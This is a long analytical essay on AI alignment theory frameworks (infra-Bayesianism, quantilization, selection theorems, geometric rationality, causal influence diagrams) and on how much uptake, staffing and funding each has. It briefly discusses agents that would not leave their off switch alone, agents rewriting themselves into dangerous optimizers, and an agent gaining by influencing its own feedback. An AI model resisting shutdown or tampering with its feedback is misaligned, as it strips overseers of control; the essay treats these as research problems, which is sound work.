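The question about ideal agents needs more mathematics. A rigorous version of Wentworth and Lorell's argument would have to cover agents that plan ahead, disagree about future offers and can already follow a rule like Thornley's. The shutdown problem could also provide the concrete case that Kosoy asks for. If researchers proved that no useful agent with complete preferences would leave its off switch alone, and then built a useful agent with incomplete preferences that did, expected utility would be a problem by her own standard.

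Answering the question about selected agents requires experiments. Researchers could train agents to have gaps in their preferences, continue training them on tasks with many opportunities to trade, and see whether the gaps close. They would need a reliable way to detect gaps, which is difficult even in people. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) shows how data on many people's choices can sometimes rule out that everyone's preferences are complete, and applies its methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

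*Utility Engineering* (2025) presents a way to compute utilities from language models' preferences, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates language models on the four axioms, including completeness. If a model picks each of two options half the time, it could be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. Researchers can tell which by adding a small bonus to one option and repeating the question many times, since only a model with a gap should still split its choices evenly.

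## Claims that one framework contains another

Kosoy worries little about the alternatives to expected utility, partly because she thinks expected utility contains them. Wentworth and Garrabrant make similar claims for their own frameworks:

| Source | Claim | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, *Selection Theorems* | Coherence theorems, the Good Regulator theorem and the Kelly criterion are all selection theorems | "We already have many Selection Theorems" |
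| Kosoy, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* | Wentworth's program bears on one of her subproblems, how agents form by accident | "related" |
| Kosoy, same article | Infra-Bayesianism is a case of expected utility | "a VNM zero-sum game" |
| Kosoy, same article | Nash bargaining and quantilization are cases of infra-Bayesianism | "special cases of infra-Bayesianism" |
| Garrabrant, *The Geometric Expectation* | Nash bargaining, Kelly betting and the logarithmic scoring of forecasts are one thing | "really only one instance of this pattern" |

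(VNM stands for von Neumann–Morgenstern.) Kosoy's "related" doesn't claim containment, and Garrabrant qualifies his claim with "to a certain extent". For the others, it helps to ask three questions:

- Expression: can the larger framework describe everything the smaller one describes?
- Theorems: do the smaller framework's theorems carry over?
- New results: does the translation prove anything that users of the smaller framework couldn't already prove?

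Expression alone is cheap. An astronomer who adds enough circles upon circles can reproduce almost any planetary orbit without learning why planets move.

### Theorems under one label

Coherence theorems and the Kelly criterion both fit Wentworth's broad definition of a selection theorem without being restated in new terms, so they keep all their consequences. But classifying them together doesn't show how they are related. Coherence theorems allow any utility function over money, while the Kelly criterion favors a logarithmic one.

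The Kelly criterion's place on the list also depends on what selection rewards. In the discussion of *Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be algorithmic*, one participant notes that Kelly bettors end up with most of the money in most possible worlds, but people who maximize expected money have more on average across all worlds. Betting everything on Garrabrant's coin for ten rounds yields $619 on average, compared with $148 for Kelly betting.

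Wentworth has examples of new results, but he produced them before he named the program. Garrabrant and his colleagues had built a logical inductor in the form of a market, and Wentworth proved that every logical inductor behaves like some market. He also repaired the Good Regulator theorem. He lists unifying two selection theorems as one way to contribute, but says he has no great example of that from his own work.

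### Forecasts, bets and bargains

Garrabrant's claim does well on expression. The logarithmic scoring rule gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened. Suppose the chance of rain is 70 percent, and consider three people choosing a number *q* between 0 and 1:

- A forecaster reports *q* as the chance of rain.
- A bettor puts a share *q* of her money on rain and the rest on no rain, at even odds.
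- A mediator gives a share *q* of a flowerbed to one neighbor and the rest to another, whose bargaining weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

Apart from a constant factor, all three maximize *q*<sup>0.7</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>0.3</sup>, so they all choose 0.7.

The theorems carry over less well. The usual argument for Kelly betting requires many rounds in which wealth multiplies, so it doesn't apply to neighbors who divide a flowerbed once. The translation did give Garrabrant a new argument that Kelly betting is fair to the bettor's possible future selves.

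A commenter called his work identical to ergodicity economics, which Ole Peters and Alex Adamou have developed since about 2011. That seems too strong, because ergodicity economics is mainly about how wealth grows over time, but the two do overlap on betting.

### Quantilization as a worst case

A quantilizer starts with a reference distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It keeps a fixed top fraction of them, ranked by utility, and picks one at random according to the reference probabilities. This is meant to get good results without optimizing so hard that small errors in the utility function become disastrous.

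In April 2023 Kosoy wrote that an upcoming article by Appel would show how quantilization and Nash bargaining fit into infra-Bayesianism. The article, *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023), had appeared by 10 May. Appel swaps the roles of probabilities and utilities. An infrafunction describes an agent that is unsure of its utility function rather than the probabilities, and that evaluates each lottery by the least favorable utility function in a set.

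Suppose a garden controller has 100 watering schedules, all equally likely under the reference distribution. It scores the best schedule at 10 points, the next at 9.9, and so on down to 0.1. These scores may be wrong by an average of 0.05 points per schedule, or 5 points in total, and that error might all fall on one schedule.

| The controller picks at random from | Average score | Largest possible loss from errors | Worst case |
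|---|---|---|---|
| The best schedule only | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The top 10 | 9.55 | 0.5 | 9.05 |
| The top 50 | 7.55 | 0.1 | 7.45 |
| All 100 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 5 |

Picking from the top 10 has the best worst case of any policy, so a controller with these doubts acts as a 10 percent quantilizer. In general, if the agent chooses action *a* with probability μ(*a*), the reference probability is ν(*a*) and the average error is at most ε, the worst case is

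$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[U(a)]-\epsilon\,\max_a\frac{\mu(a)}{\nu(a)}$$

Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilization, and Kosoy had already proved this. Appel adds a family of methods between quantilizing and maximizing. If the bound is on the root mean square of the errors rather than their average, the best response favors actions in proportion to how far they exceed some threshold. A schedule 3 points above the threshold is then three times as likely to be chosen as one that is 1 point above it. If the bound is on the largest error, the best response is to maximize.

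Appel also wanted to answer a standard objection to agents that randomize, which is that a smarter agent would rewrite itself to stop choosing inferior actions. An agent that randomizes because it doubts its own utility function has no reason to do this, and Appel proves that, if it updates correctly, it never expects to do better by switching to another goal. A commenter replied that this stability comes mostly from the bound on errors. If the bound holds, plans to build a dangerous optimizer must already be rare in the reference distribution, so an ordinary quantilizer is stable too. The hard part is finding a reference distribution for which the bound holds.

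### Nash bargaining as a worst case

Appel proves that the geometric average of any collection of nonnegative utility functions is an infrafunction, but doesn't know which utility functions the agent is then assuming the worst about. As an illustration, take two people with equal bargaining weights and expected utilities *x* and *y*. When both are positive,

$$\sqrt{xy}=\min_{t>0}\ \frac12\Big(tx+\frac{y}{t}\Big)$$

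With *x* = 4 and *y* = 9, the right side is 6.5 at *t* = 1, 6 at *t* = 1.5 and 7.5 at *t* = 3. The minimum is 6, which is √36. Each value of *t* weights the two people's utilities differently, so Nash bargaining amounts to maximizing a weighted sum in which an adversary sets the least favorable exchange rate between them. This explains why the merged paperclip and staple AI prefers the coin flip. If it makes only paperclips, the adversary can make paperclips count for almost nothing, but if it flips a coin, the adversary can do no better than weight the two equally.

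The function √(*xy*) meets the formal conditions for an infrafunction, which only has to be concave and upper semicontinuous (its value at a point can't be below the limit of the values around it). It doesn't quite meet the conditions for an infradistribution, which must also have limited steepness. If we treat *x* and *y* as one payoff to an agent that doesn't know which person it is, then with *y* = 1, raising *x* from 0 to 0.0001 raises √(*xy*) from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times as much, and smaller steps give even larger ratios. Limiting *t* to between 0.1 and 10 fixes this and doesn't change the result when both utilities are between 0.01 and 1. So Kosoy's claim is true of infra-Bayesianism as Appel extended it, but under the original definition it fails when someone might get nothing.

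The translation also gives geometric rationality a general rule for updating. When the California job falls through for Garrabrant's couple, Appel's rule multiplies Alice's and Bob's remaining utilities by 0.2, the chance of no job, and adds the utility each had expected from California, 1.6 for Alice and 8 for Bob. Atlanta and Boston then get the same scores as before the news, so the couple sticks with Atlanta. Garrabrant had defended this behavior with an example, and Appel's theorem covers every infrafunction.

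A commenter on the article described two more benefits. When two agents merge geometrically, the result is an infrafunction that can itself be merged with others, whereas Nash bargaining on its own only picks the best plan. Geometric averages of infrafunctions also always exist if we ignore their overall scale, which isn't true of ordinary averages of utilities. For example, suppose the *n*th utility function in an endless list has probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> and gives 4<sup>*n*</sup> points to one of two outcomes, alternating between them. The functions then contribute 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on to the average difference between the outcomes, and the sum never converges. The commenter only sketched the mathematics.

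### Is infra-Bayesianism just game theory?

In *$500 Bounty/Contest* (2023), Wentworth used Kosoy's point about expected utility to criticize infra-Bayesianism. As far as he could tell, an infra-Bayesian agent was an ordinary Bayesian playing a zero-sum game against an adversary, and the theory's developers had chosen to "rederive a bunch of game theory" in needlessly abstract language. For example, the agent's set of possible environments is convex because the adversary can randomize between any two of them.

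He offered $500 for an explanation in these terms, or an account of where the translation fails, and other people added $980. According to *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra bayes* (2023), nobody did exactly what he asked. He paid 75 percent of the money to David Matolcsi for *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, which he found excellent but contains no mathematics.

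Some of the complaint is fair. Kosoy herself says the infra-Bayesian update rule is equivalent to one that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler already described in different mathematical language.

But the adversary differs from an ordinary belief because the probability it picks depends on the bet. With the urn of red and black balls, it picks the lowest chance of red when the agent holds a ticket on red and the highest when the agent holds a ticket on black, whereas a von Neumann–Morgenstern agent would use one probability for both. So expected utility can describe each game separately, but not the agent's choices across games.

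Theorems about expected utility may therefore need repairs. Kosoy conjectured a condition under which an option could be an infra-Bayesian agent's only best choice. On the Alignment Forum, harfe gave a counterexample in which each option has a range of possible results, from 0 up to some limit. The option with the widest range meets Kosoy's condition but can never be the only best choice, because a wider range can't have a better worst case. Harfe suggested that a stronger condition might make the conjecture true.

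Infra-Bayesianism has a stronger claim to new results. Its regret bounds apply to an agent learning which credal set is the true one, a problem that doesn't arise if the agent already knows what the adversary can do. Kosoy also sees no way for other approaches to nonrealizability to reproduce infra-Bayesianism's treatment of Newcomb's problem or its physicalism.

She has recast one of those other approaches, agnostic learning, in infra-Bayesian terms. An agnostic guarantee weakens in proportion to the distance between the truth and the agent's closest hypothesis. Suppose that hypothesis puts the chance of rain at 80 percent. It can be rewritten as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis that a one-dollar ticket on rain is worth at least 80 cents, minus a cent for every percentage point by which the real chance differs. If the real chance is 60 percent, the ticket is worth 60 cents, so the rewritten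 hypothesis is still true. This recasting provides a notion of Bayesian optimality that implies agnostic guarantees. The conventional approach appears to lack such a notion.

### When each framework contains the other

Expected utility theory and infra-Bayesianism each contain the other. Infra-Bayesianism reduces to expected utility when the credal set has only one member, and it can be expressed within expected utility theory as a game against an adversary. Wentworth's and Kosoy's programs overlap in a similar way. Kosoy's finished theory is supposed to cover Wentworth's subject, and Wentworth could count any theorem about the structure of low-regret agents as a selection theorem.

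Geometry has a famous case of two frameworks that each contain the other. Mathematicians can model the hyperbolic plane, where a line has many parallels through a given point, inside an ordinary Euclidean disk. They can also model the Euclidean plane as a curved surface inside hyperbolic space. Containing the other doesn't make either geometry more fundamental. The disk model was still important because it showed that Euclid's parallel postulate doesn't follow from his other axioms.

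Behavior can't establish which framework is more fundamental either. For any agent that follows the worst-case rule, Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, constructs a continuum of representations that all imply the same choices. The same is true of agents that, like Wentworth's committee, accept a change only if it is an improvement by every standard in a set. A simpler example is that ordinary, geometric and harmonic expectations are equivalent for a single agent.

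The best argument for counting containment as progress comes from physics. Newton's laws explained both Kepler's elliptical orbits and Galileo's falling bodies, and they also corrected Kepler, since planets pull each other slightly off their ellipses. Lanzani (2023), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, similarly accounts for several decision rules with one model. Lanzani's agent has several models of the world and fears that the true one is missing, but is less concerned when a model explains past observations well. In the long run, the agent may maximize expected utility, follow the worst-case rule or use robust control, an intermediate kind of caution, depending on how quickly unexplained observations make it lose confidence. A notation can also lead to new findings. The 2019 diagrams of AI safety proposals, for example, revealed that an agent might gain by influencing its own feedback.

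The case for relabeling is that some frameworks are so broad that belonging to them means little. Appel's main theorem is that every concave, upper semicontinuous way of scoring lotteries is a worst case over some set of utility functions. So if we learn that Nash bargaining is an infrafunction, we learn little more than that it never values a mixture below the average of its parts. Although the mathematics is the same, the commenter who described the benefits of merging thought that Kosoy and Appel use infrafunctions to get guarantees, while someone interested in bargaining uses them to represent a capacity for compromise.

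I think the translations of quantilization and Nash bargaining are progress, because they produced a new family of optimizers and a general update rule. But they can't determine which rule an agent should follow. For example, Appel's framework accommodates the ordinary average, the geometric average and the minimum, which are 6.5, 6 and 4 when two people's utilities are 4 and 9.

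## Who works on each framework

Most of the work on each framework comes from its originator and a few people close to them. At least one outsider has contributed to each of the five, though usually only a single result. Kosoy recruits more actively than anyone else, but there is little evidence that outsiders have extended her theory. Researchers from one program rarely develop mathematics from another, though Appel did so with a theorem about Nash bargaining.

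### Four levels of uptake

"Uptake" could mean anything from a friendly summary to a new field of research, so it helps to separate four levels:

1. Explained: someone other than the originator writes an introduction or a critique.
2. Extended from inside: the originator's students, employees or regular coauthors supply new theorems or definitions.
3. Extended from outside: people with no such tie do the same.
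4. Repurposed: someone uses the framework for a purpose that the originator didn't set.

A citation alone doesn't count at any level. Conant and Ashby's paper on good regulators has been popular for decades, but a writer who cites it only for its title isn't using the theorem. Earlier work that fits a framework's label doesn't count either. Linsefors and her coauthors had already written their paper on learning algorithms when she offered it to Wentworth as a selection theorem.

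### Where the headcounts come from

The most useful staffing estimates come from two annual surveys, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and its 2025 successor from Arb Research. They count full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. The reviewers used only public information, spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the topics.

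For the 2025 survey, they collected more than 3,000 links, used a language model to filter and sort them, then reviewed the results by hand. They showed a draft to ten friends and later asked 50 safety researchers for a quick check. Kosoy commented on both surveys and Wentworth on the second, so both had a chance to correct the entries they know best.

The process of estimating headcounts can be informal. For example, the 2024 survey first listed Altair's research group, Dovetail, as having between 1 and 10 full-time workers. Altair replied in the comments that he would call it 2, averaged over the year, and the reviewers changed the entry. His figure is probably more accurate, but it is one person's recollection of a group he runs.

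The larger numbers are even rougher. The reviewers estimated that over 1,000 people, mainly at the big AI companies, worked on adjusting the behavior of existing models in 2024, and over 500 in 2025. It's unlikely that half of them left, since the reviewers also think the whole field is growing by about 20 percent a year. A change between surveys is therefore weak evidence on its own that the number of people changed. But the gap between hundreds of people and two or three is much too large to be explained by errors in the method.

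The lists of publications also need checking. A commenter from AE Studio reported that all three outputs listed for the company in the 2025 survey had made-up titles, though the links led to real work, and that a critique listed there didn't exist. The survey's website, Shallow Review, counts six papers for Kosoy's agenda, but one of them is LessWrong's index page for posts about infra-Bayesianism.

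Neither survey has an entry for selection theorems or geometric rationality. Arb Research warns that an omission isn't strong evidence against anyone's relevance, but these omissions do suggest that neither framework has a visible group of people who would describe it as their main job.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Both surveys estimate that three people work full-time on the learning-theoretic agenda, the only one of the five frameworks with the same specific estimate in both years. The 2024 entry names Kosoy and Appel, and the 2025 entry adds Gergely Szücs.

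*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* found $123,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. The named funders were EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's support was indirect, because it paid Kosoy for work on a different approach to safety. The announced money would come to about $20,000 a year for each of three full-time researchers, so some funding probably went unannounced. The 2025 survey adds two funders, Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but gives no amounts.

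Kosoy has tried several ways to bring in new people. She took on students through MATS, a program that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, starting with its winter 2022 cohort. In late 2023 she reported that one of those students had a long-term position working on the agenda. She also planned an internship in Israel but postponed it indefinitely because of the war. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, offered a prize for contributions to the agenda, though this counts as uptake only if an entry extends the theory.

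She published her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* because people often asked her for study material, and she still uses it with her MATS students. Video lectures followed in October 2024. In February 2025 she asked how many people would be interested in a mentorship program of her own, and in January 2026 she invited applications, now closed, to work with her through PIBBSS, another research fellowship. It's too early to judge the 2026 round by its results, since new students have to learn the theory before they can extend it.

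The earlier recruitment did produce research. The 2024 outputs include Gabor's approach to bargaining, work on quantum mechanics in infra-Bayesian physicalism, and work on the running time of string machines, which are a formal language for building hypotheses. The 2025 list includes an introduction to infra-Bayesianism by Brittany Gelb and a paper by Marcus Ogren on physicalism without the monotonicity principle. Appel has contributed the most. He joined an agenda that Kosoy had started, which is evidence that she could attract a collaborator, but he also helped create infra-Bayesianism, so his later papers on it build on his own work.

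David Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy at MATS and later won most of Wentworth's bounty for explaining it, but by 2024 he had moved to a different theoretical program at the Alignment Research Center. Both surveys list him as the agenda's critic. His case is good evidence for the first level of uptake, as is the entry on infra-Bayesianism in nLab, a wiki for mathematicians.

Evidence for the third level is harder to find. The clearest case is harfe's counterexample to one of Kosoy's conjectures, which required understanding the theory well enough to find a mistake in it. But one counterexample on a forum is much weaker evidence than an outside research group building on her regret bounds would be.

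### Has the UK institute funded any of them?

AISI's Alignment Project could change this. It began in the summer of 2025 and offers grants of up to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. On 20 February 2026 the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, was available for some 60 projects. That averages about £450,000 per project, several times the publicly announced funding for Kosoy's whole agenda in 2023 and 2024.

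In the project's list of open problems, AISI's *Learning Theory* includes essentially Kosoy's problem of finding a frugal universal prior, and adds the requirement that a computer can calculate the regret in a reasonable time. The page cites her work from 2022 and 2023 and suggests two of her hypothesis languages as starting points. Another question on the page concerns agents with an internal channel for running programs. These closely resemble her metacognitive agents, but the page doesn't cite her there.

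AISI invited outside researchers to work on a problem Kosoy had formulated, which is more than a passing citation. But listing an open problem doesn't yet extend Kosoy's work or fund it. The best evidence of funding is that Arb Research's survey names AISI among the agenda's funders. The survey gives no amount or project title, though, and it covers work only up to 30 November 2025, before the February announcement. So AISI has probably supported Kosoy's agenda in some way, but the survey doesn't establish that the money came from the Alignment Project.

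Neither survey lists AISI as a funder of the other four frameworks. For the agent structure problem, this is only weak evidence that AISI doesn't fund the work, because the 2025 entry that covers it lists no funders. AISI plans other academic grants but doesn't expect to run a similar program in 2026, so a second round is unlikely to fund these frameworks soon.

### Selection theorems

Wentworth's program has had many readers. The first level includes the newcomer's explanation for a student contest, DragonGod's long review, and another commenter's analysis of how selection theorems are supposed to support conclusions about real agents.

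New theorems have been much rarer. In 2022 a small team at AI Safety Camp, mentored by Wentworth, looked for selection theorems that would explain modularity. The team surveyed biologists' theories of why organisms are modular and published ten experiments for others to run. This work attempted to extend the program, but it was only preparation for a theorem. One member, Lucius Bushnaq, later joined the evaluation company Apollo Research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists him there in a group whose work includes breaking neural networks down into components.

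A reviewer who thought highly of Wentworth's original post wrote that they hadn't seen much research into selection theorems in the couple of years since. The surveys support this impression. The 2025 survey lists Wentworth under two other topics, his theory of natural abstractions (concepts that many different minds would learn) and the mathematics of AI systems that accept correction. Each topic has an estimated 1 to 10 full-time workers, who shouldn't be counted as working on selection theorems.

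Nayebi's 2026 paper is the best evidence that the program has spread. He has no evident tie to Wentworth, yet he put "selection theorems" in his title and uses the phrase to describe his main results, not just to cite related work. He did what the program asks by deriving facts about an agent's memory and world model from its performance across a range of tasks. He presented the paper that August at a peer-reviewed conference on uncertainty in AI.

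Nayebi took only the question and the name from Wentworth, and built his proof on the betting procedure from Richens and colleagues. One would expect a common method to spread roughly this way, since it doesn't come with any particular mathematics. But it's hard to say how much would be different if Wentworth had never named the program, because Nayebi could have proved the same theorems under another name.

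### The agent structure problem

The agent structure problem has passed between more people than any of the other frameworks, from Garrabrant to Wentworth and then to Altair. If Garrabrant originated it, the problem reached the third level early, because Wentworth and Altair took it up for their own research programs. They extended only the statement of the problem, since nobody has proved the theorem.

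Most of the organized work now takes place at Dovetail. The 2024 survey lists five people, with Altair's estimate of two full-time equivalents. It also lists $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes small grants, and describes the group's output so far as "mostly exposition but it's early days". The 2025 survey names the same five people in a broader entry on agent foundations, which lists ten outputs but gives no headcount. Only some of these outputs come from Dovetail, including Altair's report on its first fellowship.

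Altair runs the fellowship with Alfred Harwood, who wrote the explanation of the Good Regulator theorem. Six fellows from the cohort that began in November 2025 have described their projects:

- Santiago Cifuentes extended the theorem that general agents contain world models.
- Margot Stakenborg compared the meanings of "world model" in different fields.
- A third fellow studied when a finite-state machine can reproduce an agent's behavior.
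- A fourth summarized results that connect preferences, expected utility and reward, and hoped to have a computer check some of the proofs.
- A fifth examined what Wentworth's natural abstractions assume about the world.
- A sixth wrote an introduction to computational mechanics, which studies what a system must remember to predict a process.

The first three bear fairly directly on what is inside a capable agent, while the other three concern neighboring topics. Counting Dovetail's members would therefore overstate how many people are trying to prove Altair's theorem, and nobody has published a figure for 2026. But the fellowship regularly brings in new people who have a reason to read about the problem, and selection theorems have no similar source of newcomers.

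### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt's framework has the strongest institutional backing. Arb Research lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among Google DeepMind's safety teams and names Everitt, Richens and Kenton among the company's safety researchers. It gives no headcount for the group, but the previous year's estimate was 1 to 10 full-time workers, with Everitt, Matt MacDermott, Francis Rhys Ward, Richens and Ryan Carey as examples. The funders were Google DeepMind, EA Funds and the small-grants platform Manifund. Public grant lists don't include company salaries, so the group's budget can't be compared with Dovetail's $60,000.

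Academic coauthors do much of the work and have kept developing the notation. One 2025 paper, by Jack Foxabbott, Rohan Subramani and Ward, covers diagrams with several agents who have beliefs about one another's beliefs. Ward was already part of the group, so the paper belongs to the second level.

Koen Holtman has also used the diagrams independently. His *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* use the notation to design agents with built-in safety mechanisms. Everitt and his colleagues had mainly used it to find out what an agent would gain by influencing its surroundings. Holtman's papers therefore reached the third level and arguably the fourth, but they date from 2020 and 2021, and two papers by one author don't amount to a tradition.

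More recently, researchers outside the group have built on its theorems about world models. Nayebi and Cifuentes both extended the 2025 version within about a year. Building on that version doesn't require causal influence diagrams, so it would be misleading to count this work as adoption of the notation.

### Geometric rationality

No published source reports how many people work on geometric rationality, or any grant or fellowship for it. The 2025 survey lists a paper by Garrabrant and several coauthors, but that paper is about a theory of how causes at different levels of description fit together, not geometric rationality.

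A few people have nevertheless taken the idea seriously on their own initiative. StrivingForLegibility worked out when changing the type of average affects a single agent. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* tries to turn essays about how people might reason into a design for an artificial agent, which comes close to giving them a new purpose. Appel's update rule applies to geometric averages, though he was working on a different problem.

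Each of these extends Garrabrant's work with mathematics or a construction that was missing from it. Only a few people contributed, and they worked separately. The many people who use Kelly betting or Nash bargaining don't count as contributors, because both methods are decades older than Garrabrant's essays.

### The evidence side by side

The headcounts below are full-time equivalents from the two surveys, and the funding covers only what someone announced publicly.

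| Framework | People | Funding | Explained by others | Extended from inside | Extended from outside | New purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 (2024 and 2025) | $123,000 (2023–24) | Matolcsi, nLab | Appel, Gabor, Ogren | harfe's counterexample | No clear case |
| Selection theorems | No estimate | None listed | Contest entry, DragonGod | Modularity project (2022) | Nayebi (2026) | No clear case |
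| Agent structure problem | About 2 at Dovetail (2024) | $60,000 (2023–24) | Dovetail's expositions | Dovetail fellows | Wentworth, Altair | No clear case |
| Causal influence diagrams | 1–10 (2024) | Google DeepMind and small grants, no total | *Shallow review* entries | Ward and coauthors | Holtman (2020–21) | Holtman's agent designs |
| Geometric rationality | No estimate | None listed | *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* | None found | StrivingForLegibility, Appel | Agent design, arguably |

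For the agent structure problem, "inside" means Altair's group and "outside" means people other than Garrabrant who developed his question.

The rows aren't fully independent. Cifuentes is a fellow at a group devoted to agent structure, but he extended a theorem that came partly from Google DeepMind. Nayebi extended the same theorem under Wentworth's label. Counting each paper once for every framework it involves would give four cases of uptake, but there are only two researchers strengthening one result.

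## Why frameworks stay with their founders or spread

A research program depends on its founder when one person sets its direction, decides what counts as a good result and knows things about it that nobody has written down. One way to measure this dependence is by how far an outsider could get with only the published material.

Kosoy's agenda shows that a research program can depend on its founder even when she seeks collaborators. In *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship*, she wrote that she had new problems beyond those in her original essay, and advised interested people to contact her to hear about them. In *Agent foundations track in MATS*, she linked to three pieces of work by her students but said the most impressive one was still unpublished. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, proposed a program whose participants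 would choose projects from a list she provided. A commenter asked to see the list before spending time on an application.

### Do alignment researchers stack?

Nate Soares thinks the problem is more general. According to Kosoy's summary, Soares's post "AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack" argues that adding researchers to the same program doesn't help much. A novelist doesn't finish sooner with the help of a second writer who has a different plot in mind. If alignment theory is similar, a funder who wants faster progress has to find new founders instead of assistants for the existing ones.

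Kosoy replied in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that this is not at all true of her program, which has various "shovel-ready problems" that people can work on in parallel. She wrote the article partly to recruit such people. She also wanted to stop repeatedly explaining the motivation for her mathematics in private conversations. Having to explain it this way shows how a framework can depend on its founder.

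The results of Kosoy's students suggest that she is at least partly right. But each new student needs some of her time, and she once planned to spend only about four hours a week on mentoring, which is enough for four people at an hour each. Parallel work also has to be combined at the end, which she expects will take further research.

Soares's observation could mean that early theory is impossible to divide, in which case recruitment won't help. It could also mean that founders haven't divided it yet, in which case they could fix the problem by publishing precise open questions and explaining how to recognize an answer.

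### Testing the usual explanations

The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* gives a rough idea of how much study it takes to join Kosoy's program. It lists 15 textbooks, but only particular chapters or parts of 12 of them. The subjects include category theory, functional analysis, tree automata and bandit algorithms. The list also includes six papers on reinforcement learning, two works on agent foundations and the material on the agenda itself. Someone who finished the assigned parts of one textbook a month would need 15 months before starting on the papers. Kosoy says she hasn't read all the entries from cover to cover, so a student could probably manage with less.

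The effort of learning the mathematics plausibly keeps people away from the learning-theoretic agenda. But it can't explain why few people have adopted geometric rationality, whose central formula fits on one line and whose main examples require little more than logarithms.

Geometric rationality is a better example of an idea that stayed on a forum. Garrabrant presented it in LessWrong posts, which economists who study bargaining are unlikely to read, and the people who extended it mostly wrote there too. Selection theorems also started on LessWrong, but Nayebi used their name and question in a peer-reviewed conference paper.

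Unfamiliar notation is an obvious obstacle to the spread of infra-Bayesianism. Wentworth offered his bounty to get someone to translate the theory into ordinary game theory. Causal influence diagrams were more familiar, since decision analysts already used a version of them. Yet Holtman is the only clear example of an outsider who used Everitt's version to design agents.

Some problems are too vague to hand to someone else. Altair's proposed theorem about agent structure depends on a measure of structure that he hasn't defined, so a newcomer has to help choose the definition before proving anything. That may be why the problem has attracted people but no one has yet proved the theorem. Kosoy's conjectures are often much more precise, and harfe refuted one without joining her program. But she still has few outside contributors, so precision isn't enough to attract them.

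A related difficulty is that few tests could show whether the work is progressing. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) wrote that he had no advisors or teammates, dropped any task once he decided it wasn't valuable, and expected even incremental results to take years. He hoped to have enough for a paper by the end of his third year and a substantial body of results by the end of his sixth. A commenter asked how anyone would know whether the progress was real.

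Altair keeps a collection of examples that a good theory of optimization and agency should be able to explain, such as a ball rolling downhill, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, and biological evolution. Anyone can use these to reject a bad definition, but they are less useful for choosing between two definitions that handle every example and give different results for a neural network.

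*Agent foundations* suggests that many people don't "get" the field because it studies something in the real world with almost purely mathematical methods, so readers who expect experiments find none.

In infra-Bayesian learning theory, Appel and Kosoy improved on the best earlier regret bound, which any learning theorist would accept as progress. Even so, there is no clear sign that an outside group is trying to improve on their result.

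A lack of money has certainly limited Kosoy's recruitment. She had to cancel the 2025 mentorship program because she couldn't get funding. Funding explains the spread of selection theorems less well, because Nayebi extended them without an announced grant or fellowship for that purpose. Money also can't replace a clear problem. Kwa offered a bounty for a theorem about agent structure, but no theorem resulted.

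Finally, some founders move on to other work, as Wentworth and Garrabrant have. This could explain why selection theorems and geometric rationality have no group of full-time researchers. It can't explain the small size of Kosoy's program, which she has led since 2018. Work on the agent structure problem even grew after Garrabrant and Wentworth turned to other things, because Altair built a research group to study it.

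None of these causes is enough to keep a framework small in every case, and comparing only five frameworks can't show how much each of the seven possible causes contributes. The causes probably also make each other worse. Physics graduate students read many difficult textbooks too, but they can expect other people to understand their work and perhaps hire them.

### Standard terms or a large employer?

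Everitt's group has published its work in standard machine learning terms, and several of its members work at Google DeepMind. Either fact could explain why its results have spread further than most.

Research on universities gives some reason to think employment affects how ideas spread. Morgan, Economou and colleagues studied how five topics, including deep learning and quantum computing, reached computer science departments in the United States and Canada in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018). They matched the publication records of 2,583 professors with their hiring dates. They counted a topic as arriving by hiring if the first person in the department to work on it was a new professor who had already worked on it elsewhere and continued to publish on it.

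The researchers found 241 cases in which a department adopted a topic, and 88 of these, or 37 percent, came through hiring. Some of these would have appeared to come through hiring by chance. When the researchers randomly shuffled the papers' titles, hiring still appeared to account for 20 to 34 percent of adoptions, depending on the topic. The real share was significantly higher than the shuffled share for four topics but not for deep learning, perhaps because it was so popular that professors took it up without a new colleague introducing it.

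Morgan and colleagues then simulated the spread of ideas through the network of 205 departments, treating an idea's quality as its chance of passing from one department to another. In the simulation, ideas of equal quality spread faster and further if they started at a prestigious university. They also mention that Feynman diagrams, a notation in physics, spread through a small group of postdocs whom universities hired from a single institution.

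Alignment theory has few jobs that would let people continue working on a framework after they leave the project where they learned it. David Matolcsi left Kosoy's program and Lucius Bushnaq left Wentworth's modularity project, but neither seems to have continued the work in his new job, so neither move would count as spreading the original idea by Morgan's definition.

Everitt's group produced both causal influence diagrams and the theorem that general agents contain world models, which allows a rough comparison of the two explanations. The theorem is about states, actions and transition probabilities, which are familiar to anyone who works on reinforcement learning. Nayebi and Cifuentes each strengthened it within about a year. The diagrams are older, but people outside the group have developed them less. The researchers' employer was largely the same in both cases, so it can't explain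 this difference.

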